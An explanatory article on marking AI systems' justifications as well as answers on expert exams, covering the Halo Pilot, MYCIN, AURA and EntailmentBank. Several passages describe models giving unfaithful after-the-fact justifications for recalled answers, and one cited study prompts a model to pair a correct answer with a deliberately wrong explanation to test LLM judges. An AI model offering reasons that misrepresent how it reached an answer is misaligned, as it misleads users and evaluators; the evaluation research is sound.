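# Requiring AI systems to justify their answers to expert exam questions

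## What a justification is and why an exam might require one

Examiners can mark an AI system on its answers alone or also on its justifications, which are the reasons it presents to a reader in support of those answers. Most exams for AI systems use answer-only scoring. Researchers take questions with known answers, often from exams for students of medicine, law or science, and count how many of the system's final answers match the key, ignoring any reasons given. Examiners who mark justifications also have to decide what makes one good, which involves several separate questions.

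Answer-only scoring owes much of its popularity to the multiple-choice question. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army adopted it in 1917, and scoring machines later made it cheap enough for schools, college admissions and driving tests. Developers of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) then adopted it. According to Balepur and colleagues, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model were multiple choice, as were 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

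### One question, three responses

The 2026 Advanced Placement (AP) Chemistry exam, which American school students take for college credit, had a question much like this one:

Which bond is the most polar? (A) carbon–bromine (B) carbon–fluorine (C) carbon–chlorine

A bond is polar when one of its two atoms pulls the shared electrons harder than the other. Chemists call the strength of that pull electronegativity. The correct answer is B.

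A system can respond with the bare letter, "B", and under answer-only scoring it gets full marks. It can also print a log of its operations. Here is an invented one:

```
load table EN: C 2.55, Br 2.96, F 3.98, Cl 3.16
apply rule 17 (C, Br) -> 0.41
apply rule 17 (C, F)  -> 1.43
apply rule 17 (C, Cl) -> 0.61
sort descending, return first -> B
```

A programmer could use this to find a bug, but it is less useful to a chemist. "Apply rule 17" is an operation, so it is neither true nor false, and nobody can judge it without looking in the program to see what rule 17 does.

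Or the system can give a list of statements about chemistry:

1. The more two bonded atoms differ in electronegativity, the more polar the bond.
2. Bromine, chlorine and fluorine are all more electronegative than carbon.
3. Fluorine is the most electronegative of the three.
4. So fluorine differs from carbon more than bromine or chlorine does.
5. So the carbon–fluorine bond is the most polar, and the answer is B.

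That is a declarative justification. It consists of explicit facts, rules and inferences, and a reader can check whether each is true or valid. The reader can look up the facts and the rule in a textbook. The lines that begin with "so" depend on entailment, the relation between premises and a conclusion that a reader would normally infer from them. Even a small omission can break this relation. For example, without the statement that all three elements are more electronegative than carbon, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an element far below carbon on the scale might differ from it more than fluorine does.

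Human candidates also struggle to justify correct answers. In *About the AP Reading* (2026), an article from the American Association of Chemistry Teachers, teachers who led the marking report that many students who correctly chose carbon–fluorine made broad statements where the question needed a comparison. One of the teachers recommends a format called claim, evidence, reasoning. For a question on whether a reaction absorbs heat, the claim is that it does, the evidence is that its equilibrium constant is larger at 333 K than at 298 K, and the reasoning is that heating favours the products of a heat-absorbing reaction.

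### Two kinds of system

Much of the early work on justifications used knowledge bases, in which people write facts and rules about a subject in a formal language. An inference program combines these to reach an answer. It can record every rule it applied, and its builders can turn that record into English. The systems in the Halo Pilot, a chemistry exam for machines in the early 2000s, worked this way. Their raw records reliably show how they reached their answers, though an English version may leave steps out. Formal proofs take the same idea further. They are written in a logical language, and a computer program can check every step.

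Developers create a language model by training a neural network to predict how a text continues, rather than by writing down rules about chemistry. The model answers an exam question by generating text piece by piece. The text it generates while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought, which the user may or may not see. The explanation shown to the user is also generated text, and nothing in the method guarantees that it matches the computation that determined the answer.

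Training these models also involves marking their answers. Outcome supervision rewards only the correctness of the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by reasoning. Process supervision rewards the quality of the reasoning steps.

### Sound, helpful, faithful

A justification is sound if its premises are true and its steps support the answer. It is faithful if it reports what actually led the system to its answer. A third property is error verifiability, which *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines as how far a justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct. By this standard, a justification is poor if it leads people to accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

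Suppose a language model's training data included the bond question and its answer key. The model recalls "B" and then writes the five statements above. The justification is sound, and a student can use it to confirm the answer, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the chemistry to choose B.

A model might pick B because B was the right letter in most of the practice questions it saw, and give that as its justification. This justification is faithful but unsound, since the frequency of a letter has no bearing on bonds. It is still useful because anyone who reads it knows to check the answer.

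A wrong answer can come with a plausible justification. The most popular wrong choice in 2026 was carbon–bromine, and AACT reports the markers' impression that students expected the two elements farthest apart in the periodic table to differ most in electronegativity. A system that reasoned this way and said so would be giving a faithful justification for a wrong answer. A reader who half remembers that electronegativity varies across the table might well trust that answer more with the explanation than without it. Even a sound justification can be unhelpful, as when a page of quantum mechanics establishes the right answer but doesn't help a first-year student understand it.

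Each property needs its own kind of evidence. An expert can judge soundness from the text. To measure error verifiability, researchers have to compare readers' verdicts on answers with and without the justification. (Zhu and colleagues label the condition without it "Answer-Only", which refers to what the reader sees, not to how an exam awards marks.) Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to assess because two systems can print the same words for different reasons, so researchers have to experiment on the system itself. Zhu and colleagues leave that problem aside and define a justification as text the user sees, which excludes any hidden chain of thought.

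### How far guessing can carry a score

Suppose a system takes an exam of 100 questions with five options each. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses the other 40 at random. It can expect to guess one in five correctly, which adds 8 marks for an expected score of 68. About 12% of its correct answers (8 out of 68) would be guesses, and a marker who sees only the chosen letters can't tell which ones.

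Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use the same model in a simulation of dental and medical exams. They write it as

p = k + (1 − k)/5

where k is the probability that knowledge produces the right answer and p is the probability that the response is correct. With k = 0.6, p is 0.68. Dividing the guessing term by p gives the share of correct answers that luck supplied, (1 − k)/(1 + 4k), and this falls quickly as knowledge grows. A system that knows 20 answers expects to score 36, with 44% of its correct answers down to luck. A system that knows 95 expects 96, of which a single answer is luck. For systems near the top of the scale, then, blind guessing is a weak reason to demand justifications.

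Examiners also have an old way to correct for guessing that doesn't require reasons. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains the standard formula, which divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. For the system above, this gives 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number of answers it knows. But the formula corrects only for average luck. If 13 of the 40 guesses are right instead of 8, the raw score is 73 and the corrected score is 66.25, still 6.25 more than the system knows. In simulation, Pink and colleagues compared counting right answers with the standard correction and with a harsher rule that deducts a full mark for each error. When every question was answered and the pass mark was adjusted to each rule, all three produced identical passes and fails.

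The arithmetic assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or picks at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible." People rule out options, and machines can too. In an exercise by Frary, an examinee eliminates two of the five options on each of 24 questions and guesses among the rest. She can expect 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones, a gain of 4 points after the correction. She has some grounds for those 8 answers, but not enough to single them out. The letter she chooses can't show this, but a justification could, if it gave good reasons for ruling out two options and none for choosing among the other three.

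So the 12% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The calculation also misses a case that matters more for language models, which is an answer recalled from training data. It counts such an answer as knowledge because the system produces it reliably.

### The case for marking reasons

One practical worry is that a model may recall answers to questions it has already seen. Balepur and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension set. They also describe shortcuts, patterns in the wording of the options that let a model beat chance without knowing the subject. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) points out that a model can also select the right option while treating wrong ones as correct, so a correct choice may hide confusion about the alternatives.

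Chemistry examiners already withhold credit for answers that only recall a rule. The 2025 AP Chemistry exam asked how adding a strong acid affects the solubility of magnesium hydroxide. Students could answer that more of it dissolves just by remembering that basic salts are more soluble in acid. According to Beran (2025), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, the rule alone did not earn the point. Students also had to explain that the acid uses up hydroxide ions, which shifts the equilibrium so that more solid dissolves. Only 17% earned the point. Language models are harder to test this way than students, because a model may have memorised the explanation along with the answer, or may be able to compose one afterwards. Asking for reasons makes it harder to pass off pure recall as understanding, but doesn't rule it out.

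Reasons also show where an error lies. On the 2026 exam, some students took 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ to be larger than 1.04 × 10⁻³. AACT reports that this led some of them to a wrong claim about whether the reaction gave off heat, and others to a correct claim with a flawed justification. Scoring only the answer would fail the first group and pass the second, though both had the same trouble with exponents. A system can also choose the wrong answer but give a correct explanation. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a system asked what heat, light and sound are forms of picks "fuel", then explains that all three are forms of energy. A marker who reads the explanation could give partial credit for that knowledge.

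Requiring justifications also helps with grading the hardest questions. Scoring only the final answer requires an answer key, but when nobody has the answer yet, an expert can still check an argument for it.

### The case for marking only the answer

However, justifications take more work to grade. Beran records 713 readers for 170,283 students in 2025, or about 239 students each, and they marked against a rubric, a list of criteria and marks fixed before the grading. A program can compare letter answers with a key in seconds and will give the same score every time. That speed and consistency matter to researchers who test many models and retest them after each update.

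Marking reasons also reintroduces judgement. One response that fell short in 2025 was that more magnesium hydroxide will dissolve because the acid's hydrogen ions react with the hydroxide ions. This is true, and plenty of chemists would accept it in conversation, but the rubric required an explicit statement of the shift in equilibrium. Someone has to decide how much explanation is enough, and a candidate who understands the chemistry but writes tersely will lose marks as a result. If the user only needs the right answer, it is fair to ask why a terse system should score lower.

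Examiners can also reduce the problem of guessing more simply, by removing the answer options and asking for a number or a short phrase. Correct guesses are then much less likely, and marking stays easy. Balepur and colleagues recommend this format alongside their proposal to mark explanations. It does not help with memorised answers or with right answers that come from bad reasoning.

The obvious way to cut the cost of marking reasons is to use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's output. Researchers have to test whether the judge catches bad reasons. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests this directly. One prompt instructs a model to answer correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting at the error. An evaluating model then has to judge whether the reasoning is incorrect despite the correct answer.

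*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, has evidence for both sides. Even on the advanced problems, the five strongest models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on final answers, and only three of the ten pairwise differences between them were statistically significant. Final answers therefore barely distinguished these models, but some of their correct answers came from derivations that contained errors. When domain experts marked flawed steps in solutions with correct answers, the benchmark's arithmetic checker and its automated judge of individual steps together found only 36% of them, so for now an examiner has to pay experts to find the rest.

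## Separate marks for answers and justifications in the Halo Pilot

The professors who marked the Halo Pilot gave every response two marks, one for the answer and one for the justification. Comparing the two sets of marks can show what marking the justifications added to marking the answers. The technique behind the justifications, turning a program's record of its reasoning into English, goes back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s.

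### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules from specialists. According to one rule, roughly, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by using further rules or asking the doctor. It kept a tree of these goals and the rules it had tried for each.

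That tree made explanations easy to produce. In a consultation from Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program moves one step up the tree and prints the rule it is working on. MYCIN has already established the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs. Under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up another step, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the oxygen needs, it cites another rule. When the doctor asks about the stain, it replies "You said so," because the doctor had supplied that fact.

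These explanations are faithful because they come from the rules the program applied, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a rule is right. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a rule that recommends the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, which specialists already know but a novice couldn't learn from the rule.

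Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, turned this complaint into a general argument, which was published in a journal in 1983. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, traces the argument to an essay he wrote in 1975 on why a simple rule about young children and the antibiotic tetracycline was so hard to understand. Doctors avoid the drug in young children because it can stain growing teeth, but a rule about age alone doesn't include that reason. Clancey argued that MYCIN's rules left out two kinds of knowledge, support and strategy. Support is the facts that justify a rule, and strategy is the plan behind the order in which a doctor pursues questions. MYCIN could identify the rule that led it to ask about the hospital, but it couldn't explain why that line of enquiry was sensible at that point.

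But adding the missing reasons would not have settled whether the rules were correct. In the 1993 notes, Clancey writes that he and his colleagues once saw such reasons as objective documentation of a rule's correctness. By then he saw them as a rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and helps them improve it.

### The exam

Vulcan, a company founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft, paid for the Halo Pilot as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could tutor students and assist researchers across the sciences. It hired three teams for the pilot, a six-month trial of the best existing technology. SRI International, a research institute, led one team, with partners at Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Cycorp used Cyc, its very large knowledge base of general facts. The German firm Ontoprise built its knowledge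 base from scratch.

Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, covering chemical quantities, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. Vulcan chose these pages partly because they required little reasoning about diagrams or uncertainty, but according to one analysis they still contained nearly 100 distinct laws. Vulcan then isolated the three systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions in the style of the AP exam. Fifty were multiple choice with five options, and 25 were detailed-answer questions, mostly calculations. The other 25 were free-form questions, such as why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water doesn't. Vulcan deliberately wrote some of the free-form questions to go beyond the syllabus.

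The systems could not read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into formal logic by hand. A committee checked the translations. A translation broke the rules if a student fluent in both English and the formal language could infer anything from it that she couldn't infer from the original. This kept hints out, but people still had to understand the questions for the systems.

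Many questions had several parts. With each part counted separately, the exam had 168 items, of which 50 were multiple choice, 80 detailed-answer and 38 free-form. Three chemistry professors each marked all three systems, giving every item up to one point for correctness and up to one more for the quality of the justification. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004), the SRI team's account of the project, lists the possible marks as 0, 0.5 and 1. A perfect paper would have earned 336 points from each professor and 1,008 in all, half of them for justifications. Unlike AP students, the systems had to justify even their multiple-choice answers to get full credit.

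### Three ways to turn a proof into English

All three systems answered questions by automated deduction, which produces a proof tree. The answer is at the top, with the rules and facts that produced it below, then whatever produced those, and so on. (Later systems built similar trees out of English sentences.) A full printout would be almost unreadable. Barker and colleagues mention some of the clutter, such as steps for handling variables, splitting compound expressions and converting units. Each team had to decide what to leave out and how to put the rest into English.

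**SRI's templates.** The SRI team wrote English text by hand and attached it to the rules. For each rule worth explaining, an engineer supplied an opening text, a closing text and a list of facts to explain in between. One rule computes the concentration of ions in a solution. Its opening text states that a strong electrolyte (a substance that splits completely into ions in water) gives the maximum concentration. The closing text reports the number. The list contains one fact, whether this substance is a strong electrolyte, and that fact has a template of its own, which the program inserts in the middle. For sodium hydroxide, the result goes roughly like this:

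1. If a substance is a strong electrolyte, the concentration of ions is the maximum possible.
   - Strong acids and bases are strong electrolytes.
   - Sodium hydroxide is a strong base, so it is a strong electrolyte.
2. The concentration of ions in this solution is 1.00 molar.

Barker and colleagues reproduce an exam question that shows the method on a longer problem. The candidate has to pick the true statement about mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The system chose D, that nickel hydroxide will precipitate (come out of the solution as a solid). In its justification, it classified the reaction as one in which two compounds swap partners, identified the products as nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate, looked up nickel hydroxide in the textbook's solubility table, found it insoluble and concluded that it precipitates.

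A chemist can check each of those steps. A chemist might also notice that the second step amounts to option C, which says that nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate will be produced. The usual reason for rejecting C is that the sodium and nitrate ions stay dissolved, so no sodium nitrate forms as a separate substance. The system's justification omits this reason, so it gives good grounds for D but none for rejecting C. A grader who saw only the answer letter could not see that gap.

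The templates also allowed an explanation to differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Engineers had to write many rules twice, once in logic and once in English, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the software ensured that the two versions agreed. The facts cited in an explanation didn't even have to be the ones used in the derivation. An engineer could have attached a correct piece of chemistry to a rule that computed something else, and the professors would have seen only the correct chemistry.

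**Ontoprise's second inference.** The Ontoprise system saved its proof as data and then reasoned about it. In one example, the question asked for the acid-dissociation constant of a substance, which measures how readily an acid splits into ions. The log recorded that the system had applied a particular rule with a concentration of 0.2 and a pH of 3.0. A second run of the inference program took this log as input. Explanation rules, 138 of them beside the 345 used to find answers, picked out the important entries and put their values into English templates. The output made four points, in this order:

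1. The constant is Ka = [H⁺][A⁻]/[HA], where the brackets mean concentrations.
2. For an acid that releases one hydrogen ion per molecule, [H⁺] = [A⁻].
3. So Ka = 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.
4. Since pH = −log[H⁺], a pH of 3 means that [H⁺] = 0.001.

The arithmetic is right, but the fourth point should come before the third, which depends on it. One of the professors similarly complained that a system's output started from the answer instead of reasoning toward it. The justification also leaves out that the calculation is approximate, since it uses the full concentration of 0.2 for [HA], the acid that has not split up. Chemists routinely make this approximation, and the error here is only around half a percent because only about 0.001 has split. A free-form question elsewhere on the exam asked why such approximations are acceptable and when they fail, and all three systems did badly on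 it.

Besides filling in templates, a second round of reasoning could in principle merge repeated passages, summarise small steps or adapt the explanation to the reader. Ontoprise planned these additions but ran short of time.

Cyc could already express any statement in its knowledge base in English by assembling the sentence from translations of its parts, so Cycorp's engineers didn't need to write text for each rule. Most of their effort went into filters to stop the system from explaining everything. Arithmetic was especially difficult because Cyc spelled out every operation. Some of its justifications ran to more than 16 pages of clumsy prose. The professors rarely found an error in them, and a typical comment was that the calculations were correct but "once again buried".

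### The marks

Barker and colleagues give the overall results, averaged over the three professors:

| System | Answers | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns. SRI's 49% corresponded to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, enough for course credit at many American universities and close to the human average of 2.82. Barker and colleagues caution that the exam covered only part of the syllabus, its questions were similar but not identical to AP questions, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The comparison also uses only the answer marks. With justification marks included, SRI earned 142.5 of 336 points, or 42%.

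The results for SRI by section show how performance fell as the questions demanded more explanation:

| Section | Answers | Justifications | Justification marks, lowest to highest professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 51% | 47–54% |
| Detailed answer | 42% | 34% | 31–39% |
| Free form | 35% | 22% | 16–26% |

Ontoprise also got about 70% of the multiple-choice answers right, while Cycorp got slightly more than half. When Cycorp's system couldn't prove one of the options, it tried to disprove the others. Sometimes several remained, and it returned them all and got no credit, which explains part of the gap. In the detailed-answer section, where this tactic didn't affect the marks, Cycorp's answers were slightly better than those of the other two. SRI was well ahead on the free-form questions, for both answers and justifications.

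All three systems failed the same five questions, which were similar in kind. One asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and for an explanation if the value looked unreasonable. The usual formula ignores the hydrogen ions that water supplies, so it gives about 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. Including those ions gives a pH just below 7. To answer in full, a system has to detect that its usual method has failed and explain why. Another question asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The systems had the relevant knowledge but no procedure for comparing two concepts and reporting how they differ.

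The project estimated that each team's work cost on the order of $10,000 a page, or some $700,000 for the 70 pages. The SRI team spent about 28 person-months on its knowledge base. Only three of those went on the English explanations, so most of the labour went into the chemistry itself.

### What the justification marks measured

The justification marks depended largely on the answer marks, so SRI's scores of 49% for answers and 36% for justifications don't show that its system reasoned worse than it answered. A system that found no answer produced no justification, and a system with a wrong answer could seldom defend it convincingly. Barker and colleagues add that the professors rarely gave points for a good explanation when the answer was incorrect, so the justification marks may be artificially low.

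The multiple-choice section allows a rough correction. SRI got 35 of the 50 answers right and earned an average of 25.5 points for its justifications. If all those points came from questions it answered correctly, its justifications earned 73% of the available credit on those questions, compared with 51% across all 50. The 73% is an upper bound, since any points given for justifying wrong answers would lower it. SRI therefore lost more than a quarter of the justification credit on questions where answer-only scoring would have given it full marks.

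The same reasoning changes how the two systems compare. Over the whole exam, SRI earned about three-quarters as many points for justifications as for answers. If Cycorp had earned justification points at that rate, it would have scored about 28% for justifications instead of 24%. About two-thirds of the 12-point gap between the systems on justifications reflects Cycorp's weaker answers, and the remaining third reflects its 16-page proofs and awkward English.

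Nor did the professors have an agreed standard for what they were reading. Vulcan asked them to apply the AP guidelines, which people had written for students. Students don't hand in many pages of near-identical paragraphs, and the guidelines had nothing to offer on how to mark them. Each professor had to improvise. The points they gave SRI, out of 168, show the effect:

| Professor | Answers | Justifications | Difference |
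|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86.5 | 57 | 29.5 |
| Second | 81 | 58 | 23 |
| Third | 77 | 68 | 9 |

The first professor gave the highest marks for answers and the lowest for justifications, while the third did the reverse. SRI's justifications scored 18 percentage points lower than its answers with the first professor, but only 5 points lower with the third. In the detailed-answer section, the third professor gave slightly more for justifications (31 points) than for answers (30), so at least one justification must have earned more than its answer. Yet the professors seemed to agree more about SRI than about the other systems, at least in the multiple-choice section. Vulcan considered training its markers in future.

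A low mark for a justification didn't imply unsound reasoning. Cycorp's justifications contained few errors but got the lowest marks of the three. The professors' written comments dealt mostly with presentation. They wanted candidates to set up a problem before solving it and to round numbers properly, and one remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning. The project's members had the impression that conciseness counted for more than correctness or completeness. That is a reasonable preference in a teacher, since a tutoring program is no use if its chemistry is buried under 16 pages of arithmetic.

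The project learned more from reading the justifications than from the marks. When a question was about a general principle, for example, the systems tended to present one worked case as proof. One case doesn't establish a general claim, even a true one, and a marker who saw only the final answer couldn't have known that one case was its only support.

Written reasons can also expose false premises. SRI's knowledge engineers, who were not chemists, had unwittingly encoded the false rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons). If the rule appears in the justification, a chemist can spot it at once and correct it, which helps with every later question that depends on it. But a template might leave the rule out, and the chemist would then have to guess the error from the answer.

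### AURA

Vulcan decided that scientists should enter the knowledge themselves, because of the cost and mistakes like the one about Lewis acids. The second phase of the project began in 2004 and led to AURA, a system described in *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010). SRI built AURA with the University of Texas and Boeing. A biologist, chemist or physicist with 20 hours of training drew diagrams on screen, such as a cell linked to its parts, and AURA converted them into logical rules. A different person, with four hours of training, typed the questions in simplified English.

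AURA's reasoning was less strict than a formal proof. If a scientist's diagrams mentioned two things of the same type in the same role, the system could treat them as the same thing without proof. Gunning and colleagues admit that this step is logically unsound, but they report that it seldom went wrong and saved the scientists from specifying every detail. A justification that relied on this step would therefore include a plausible guess as well as deductions.

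AURA's explanations varied a good deal in how much they explained. One physics question asked how far a car travels as it accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds. AURA listed the given values, named the equations, solved one for the acceleration and used the result in another to get 111 metres. A student could follow and check these steps. A biology question asked whether crossing over (an exchange of DNA between chromosomes) occurs during prophase I, a stage of cell division. AURA answered yes and stated that crossing over is a part of prophase I, which only repeats the answer, although users could follow links in some explanations for more information.

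An outside company, BBN Technologies, ran the evaluation. One of its three stated questions was how well AURA answered questions and generated explanations. Two AP teachers graded transcripts of the sessions, but Gunning and colleagues report only the percentage of correct answers, and their conclusions address only question answering. They give no separate score for explanations, although such a score had been the most novel feature of the pilot that preceded this project.

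With knowledge entered by scientists who had worked with the AURA team for months, the system answered 47% of all new questions correctly in biology and 18% in chemistry. For physics, the article's text gives a figure of more than 40%, but its chart shows 36%. With a less experienced biologist's knowledge base, the answer score was 21% after 120 hours of work and 60% after 300, on a subset of new questions that the evaluators had picked to suit AURA's abilities. A team of three biologists in India, trained by local engineers, reached 75% on the full set of new biology questions.

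The chemistry result is a reason for caution about how much a justification mark could have contributed. AURA scored 73% on practice questions that the chemist had seen while entering the knowledge, but 18% on new ones. Gunning and colleagues attribute this partly to a knowledge base tuned too closely to the practice set. The new questions revealed the problem without anyone marking the justifications. Marking the justifications might not have revealed it, because a rule written to suit one practice question can still be true and produce a respectable justification for that question.

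In biology, though, answer-only scoring misled the evaluators at first. On knowledge bases built by newly trained scientists, questioners with four hours of training outscored the experts by 20%, for no obvious reason. Gunning and colleagues then found that some people had simplified the questions as they typed them in, so AURA gave the right answer without making all the inferences that the original question required. They attributed the difference to poor experimental control and discounted it. If the teachers had also marked the justifications against the original questions, they could have seen the missing inferences from the start.

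## Explanations built as chains of stated facts

The Halo teams had to write their chemistry in formal logic and translate every exam question into it. Later research kept the proof tree but replaced the logic with English sentences. Because language models write the steps, nobody has to encode a textbook by hand. But no fixed rules of inference determine which steps are allowed, so a person or a program has to judge each one.

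### From a question to a tree

A system first merges the question and one answer option into a declarative sentence, the hypothesis. One school science question describes a bar of chocolate left in the sun and asks what property changed as it melted. With the option "its shape", the hypothesis is that the shape of chocolate changes when the chocolate melts. The system then has to derive this from stated facts. Here is a slightly simplified derivation, with the support for each sentence indented below it:

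- The shape of chocolate changes when the chocolate melts.
  - Solid chocolate has a definite shape.
    - Matter in the solid phase has a definite shape.
    - Chocolate is usually a solid.
  - Melted chocolate has a variable shape.
    - Matter in the liquid phase has a variable shape.
    - Chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts.
      - Chocolate is usually a solid.
      - Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by adding heat.

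The hypothesis is the root of a tree, the sentences with nothing below them are leaves, and those in between are intermediate conclusions. Researchers call this an entailment tree because each sentence above the leaves should be entailed by the sentences directly below it.

### EntailmentBank

The chocolate question comes from EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 such trees. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* as the first dataset of entailments with more than one step. Its grade-school science questions come from a collection called ARC, and most of its facts come from WorldTree, an earlier corpus of roughly 9,000 simple science facts with explanations for 4,400 questions. A WorldTree explanation lists the facts that bear on an answer, six on average, but doesn't show how they combine.

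Three student annotators supplied the missing structure. For each question, a drag-and-drop tool showed them a pool of facts that might be relevant, and they could add any that were missing. They sorted the useful facts, combined a few into an intermediate conclusion, and worked up the tree to the hypothesis. They were told to make one inference per step and to include all the knowledge a young child would need. A different annotator then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 600 paid hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

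Dalvi and colleagues used the trees to set three tasks. In all of them, the model receives the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis, and has to produce the tree. Wrong answers therefore can't drag down the score for the justification, as they did in the Halo Pilot. The tasks differ in the facts supplied:

- **Task 1** supplies exactly the leaves of the annotators' tree, so the model only has to arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions.
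- **Task 2** adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.
- **Task 3** supplies the whole corpus, and the model has to find the facts itself.

A program scores each tree against the annotators' version, the reference. It checks whether the model chose the right leaves, and it counts a step as correct only if the step's inputs exactly match those of a step in the reference. Intermediate conclusions can be worded in many ways, so a separate language model rates how similar each one is to its counterpart, and any rated above a set threshold counts as correct. The program computes an F1 score for each of these parts, which falls when the model omits something in the reference or adds something that isn't there. A tree is perfect only if every part matches.

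Dalvi and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to write the whole tree in one go. It scored as follows on 340 test questions:

| | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Task 2 | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Task 3 | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

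The drop from Task 2 to Task 3 is partly a search problem. The corpus was too big for the model to read, so a search program picked 25 sentences, which included only 66% of the facts the model needed. But the model did worse on longer trees even when it was given every fact it needed. On Task 2, it got 79% of the one-step trees completely right, 18% of the two-step trees, and none of the 79 trees with five or more steps.

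Some of the mistakes were bad reasoning in support of a right answer. One question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room. The model was given the correct answer, which is no, and chose the right facts. But it then combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" to conclude that the person outside can see the person inside, which contradicts that answer.

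### Valid trees that lose marks

The scoring assumes that the reference is the only valid tree, apart from changes of order. That is often false. The chocolate facts also fit together like this:

1. Matter has a definite shape when solid and a variable shape when liquid, and melting turns a solid into a liquid. So melting changes the shape of a solid.
2. Chocolate is usually a solid. So the shape of chocolate changes when it melts.

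This explanation uses the same four facts as the reference and reaches the same conclusion. It gets full marks for leaves but zero for steps, because neither of its steps has the same inputs as a step in the reference. Dalvi and colleagues show a generated tree for this question that was valid and had all the right leaves but scored zero for steps. When they judged 50 of the Task 1 trees by hand, they accepted 58%, compared with about 35% by the automatic score.

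The problem is worse when systems can choose their own facts. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question whose answer is that clearing trees from land causes soil erosion. The reference explanation in WorldTree says that a tree is a plant, that plants have roots, that roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model explained that clearing a forest means cutting down trees, that tree roots decrease erosion, and that erosion therefore increases with deforestation. This is a good explanation, but it scored zero because it shared no facts with the reference.

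Jansen and colleagues measured how many relevant facts the references leave out by having experienced science teachers rate the relevance of 126,000 facts to particular questions. The teachers found about 80,000 relevant facts missing from the references, four times as many as the references contained. They also found the work hard, and two teachers rating the same fact on a four-point scale gave it the same score only 61% of the time.

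Even with these ratings, the automatic scores were far too low. Jansen and colleagues took three systems whose explanations averaged eight facts and checked by hand, on 50 questions, whether each explanation ran from question to answer without a serious gap:

| System | Complete, by comparison with the reference | Complete, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 10% | 44% |
| Fact ranker | 36% | 72% |
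| Fixed templates | 21% | 44% |

The automatic score underrates some systems more than others, so researchers cannot rely on it to compare them. It gives the templates twice the score of the text generator, while the manual check rates the two equally. Comparison with a single reference partly measures whether a system explains things the way the annotator did. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but a low score could mean either a bad justification or just a different one.

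### Building the tree one step at a time

A model that writes a whole tree at once has no mechanism to ensure that any step is valid. When Dalvi and colleagues examined individual steps from imperfect trees, the most common faults were conclusions that didn't follow from their premises and conclusions that merely repeated one of them.

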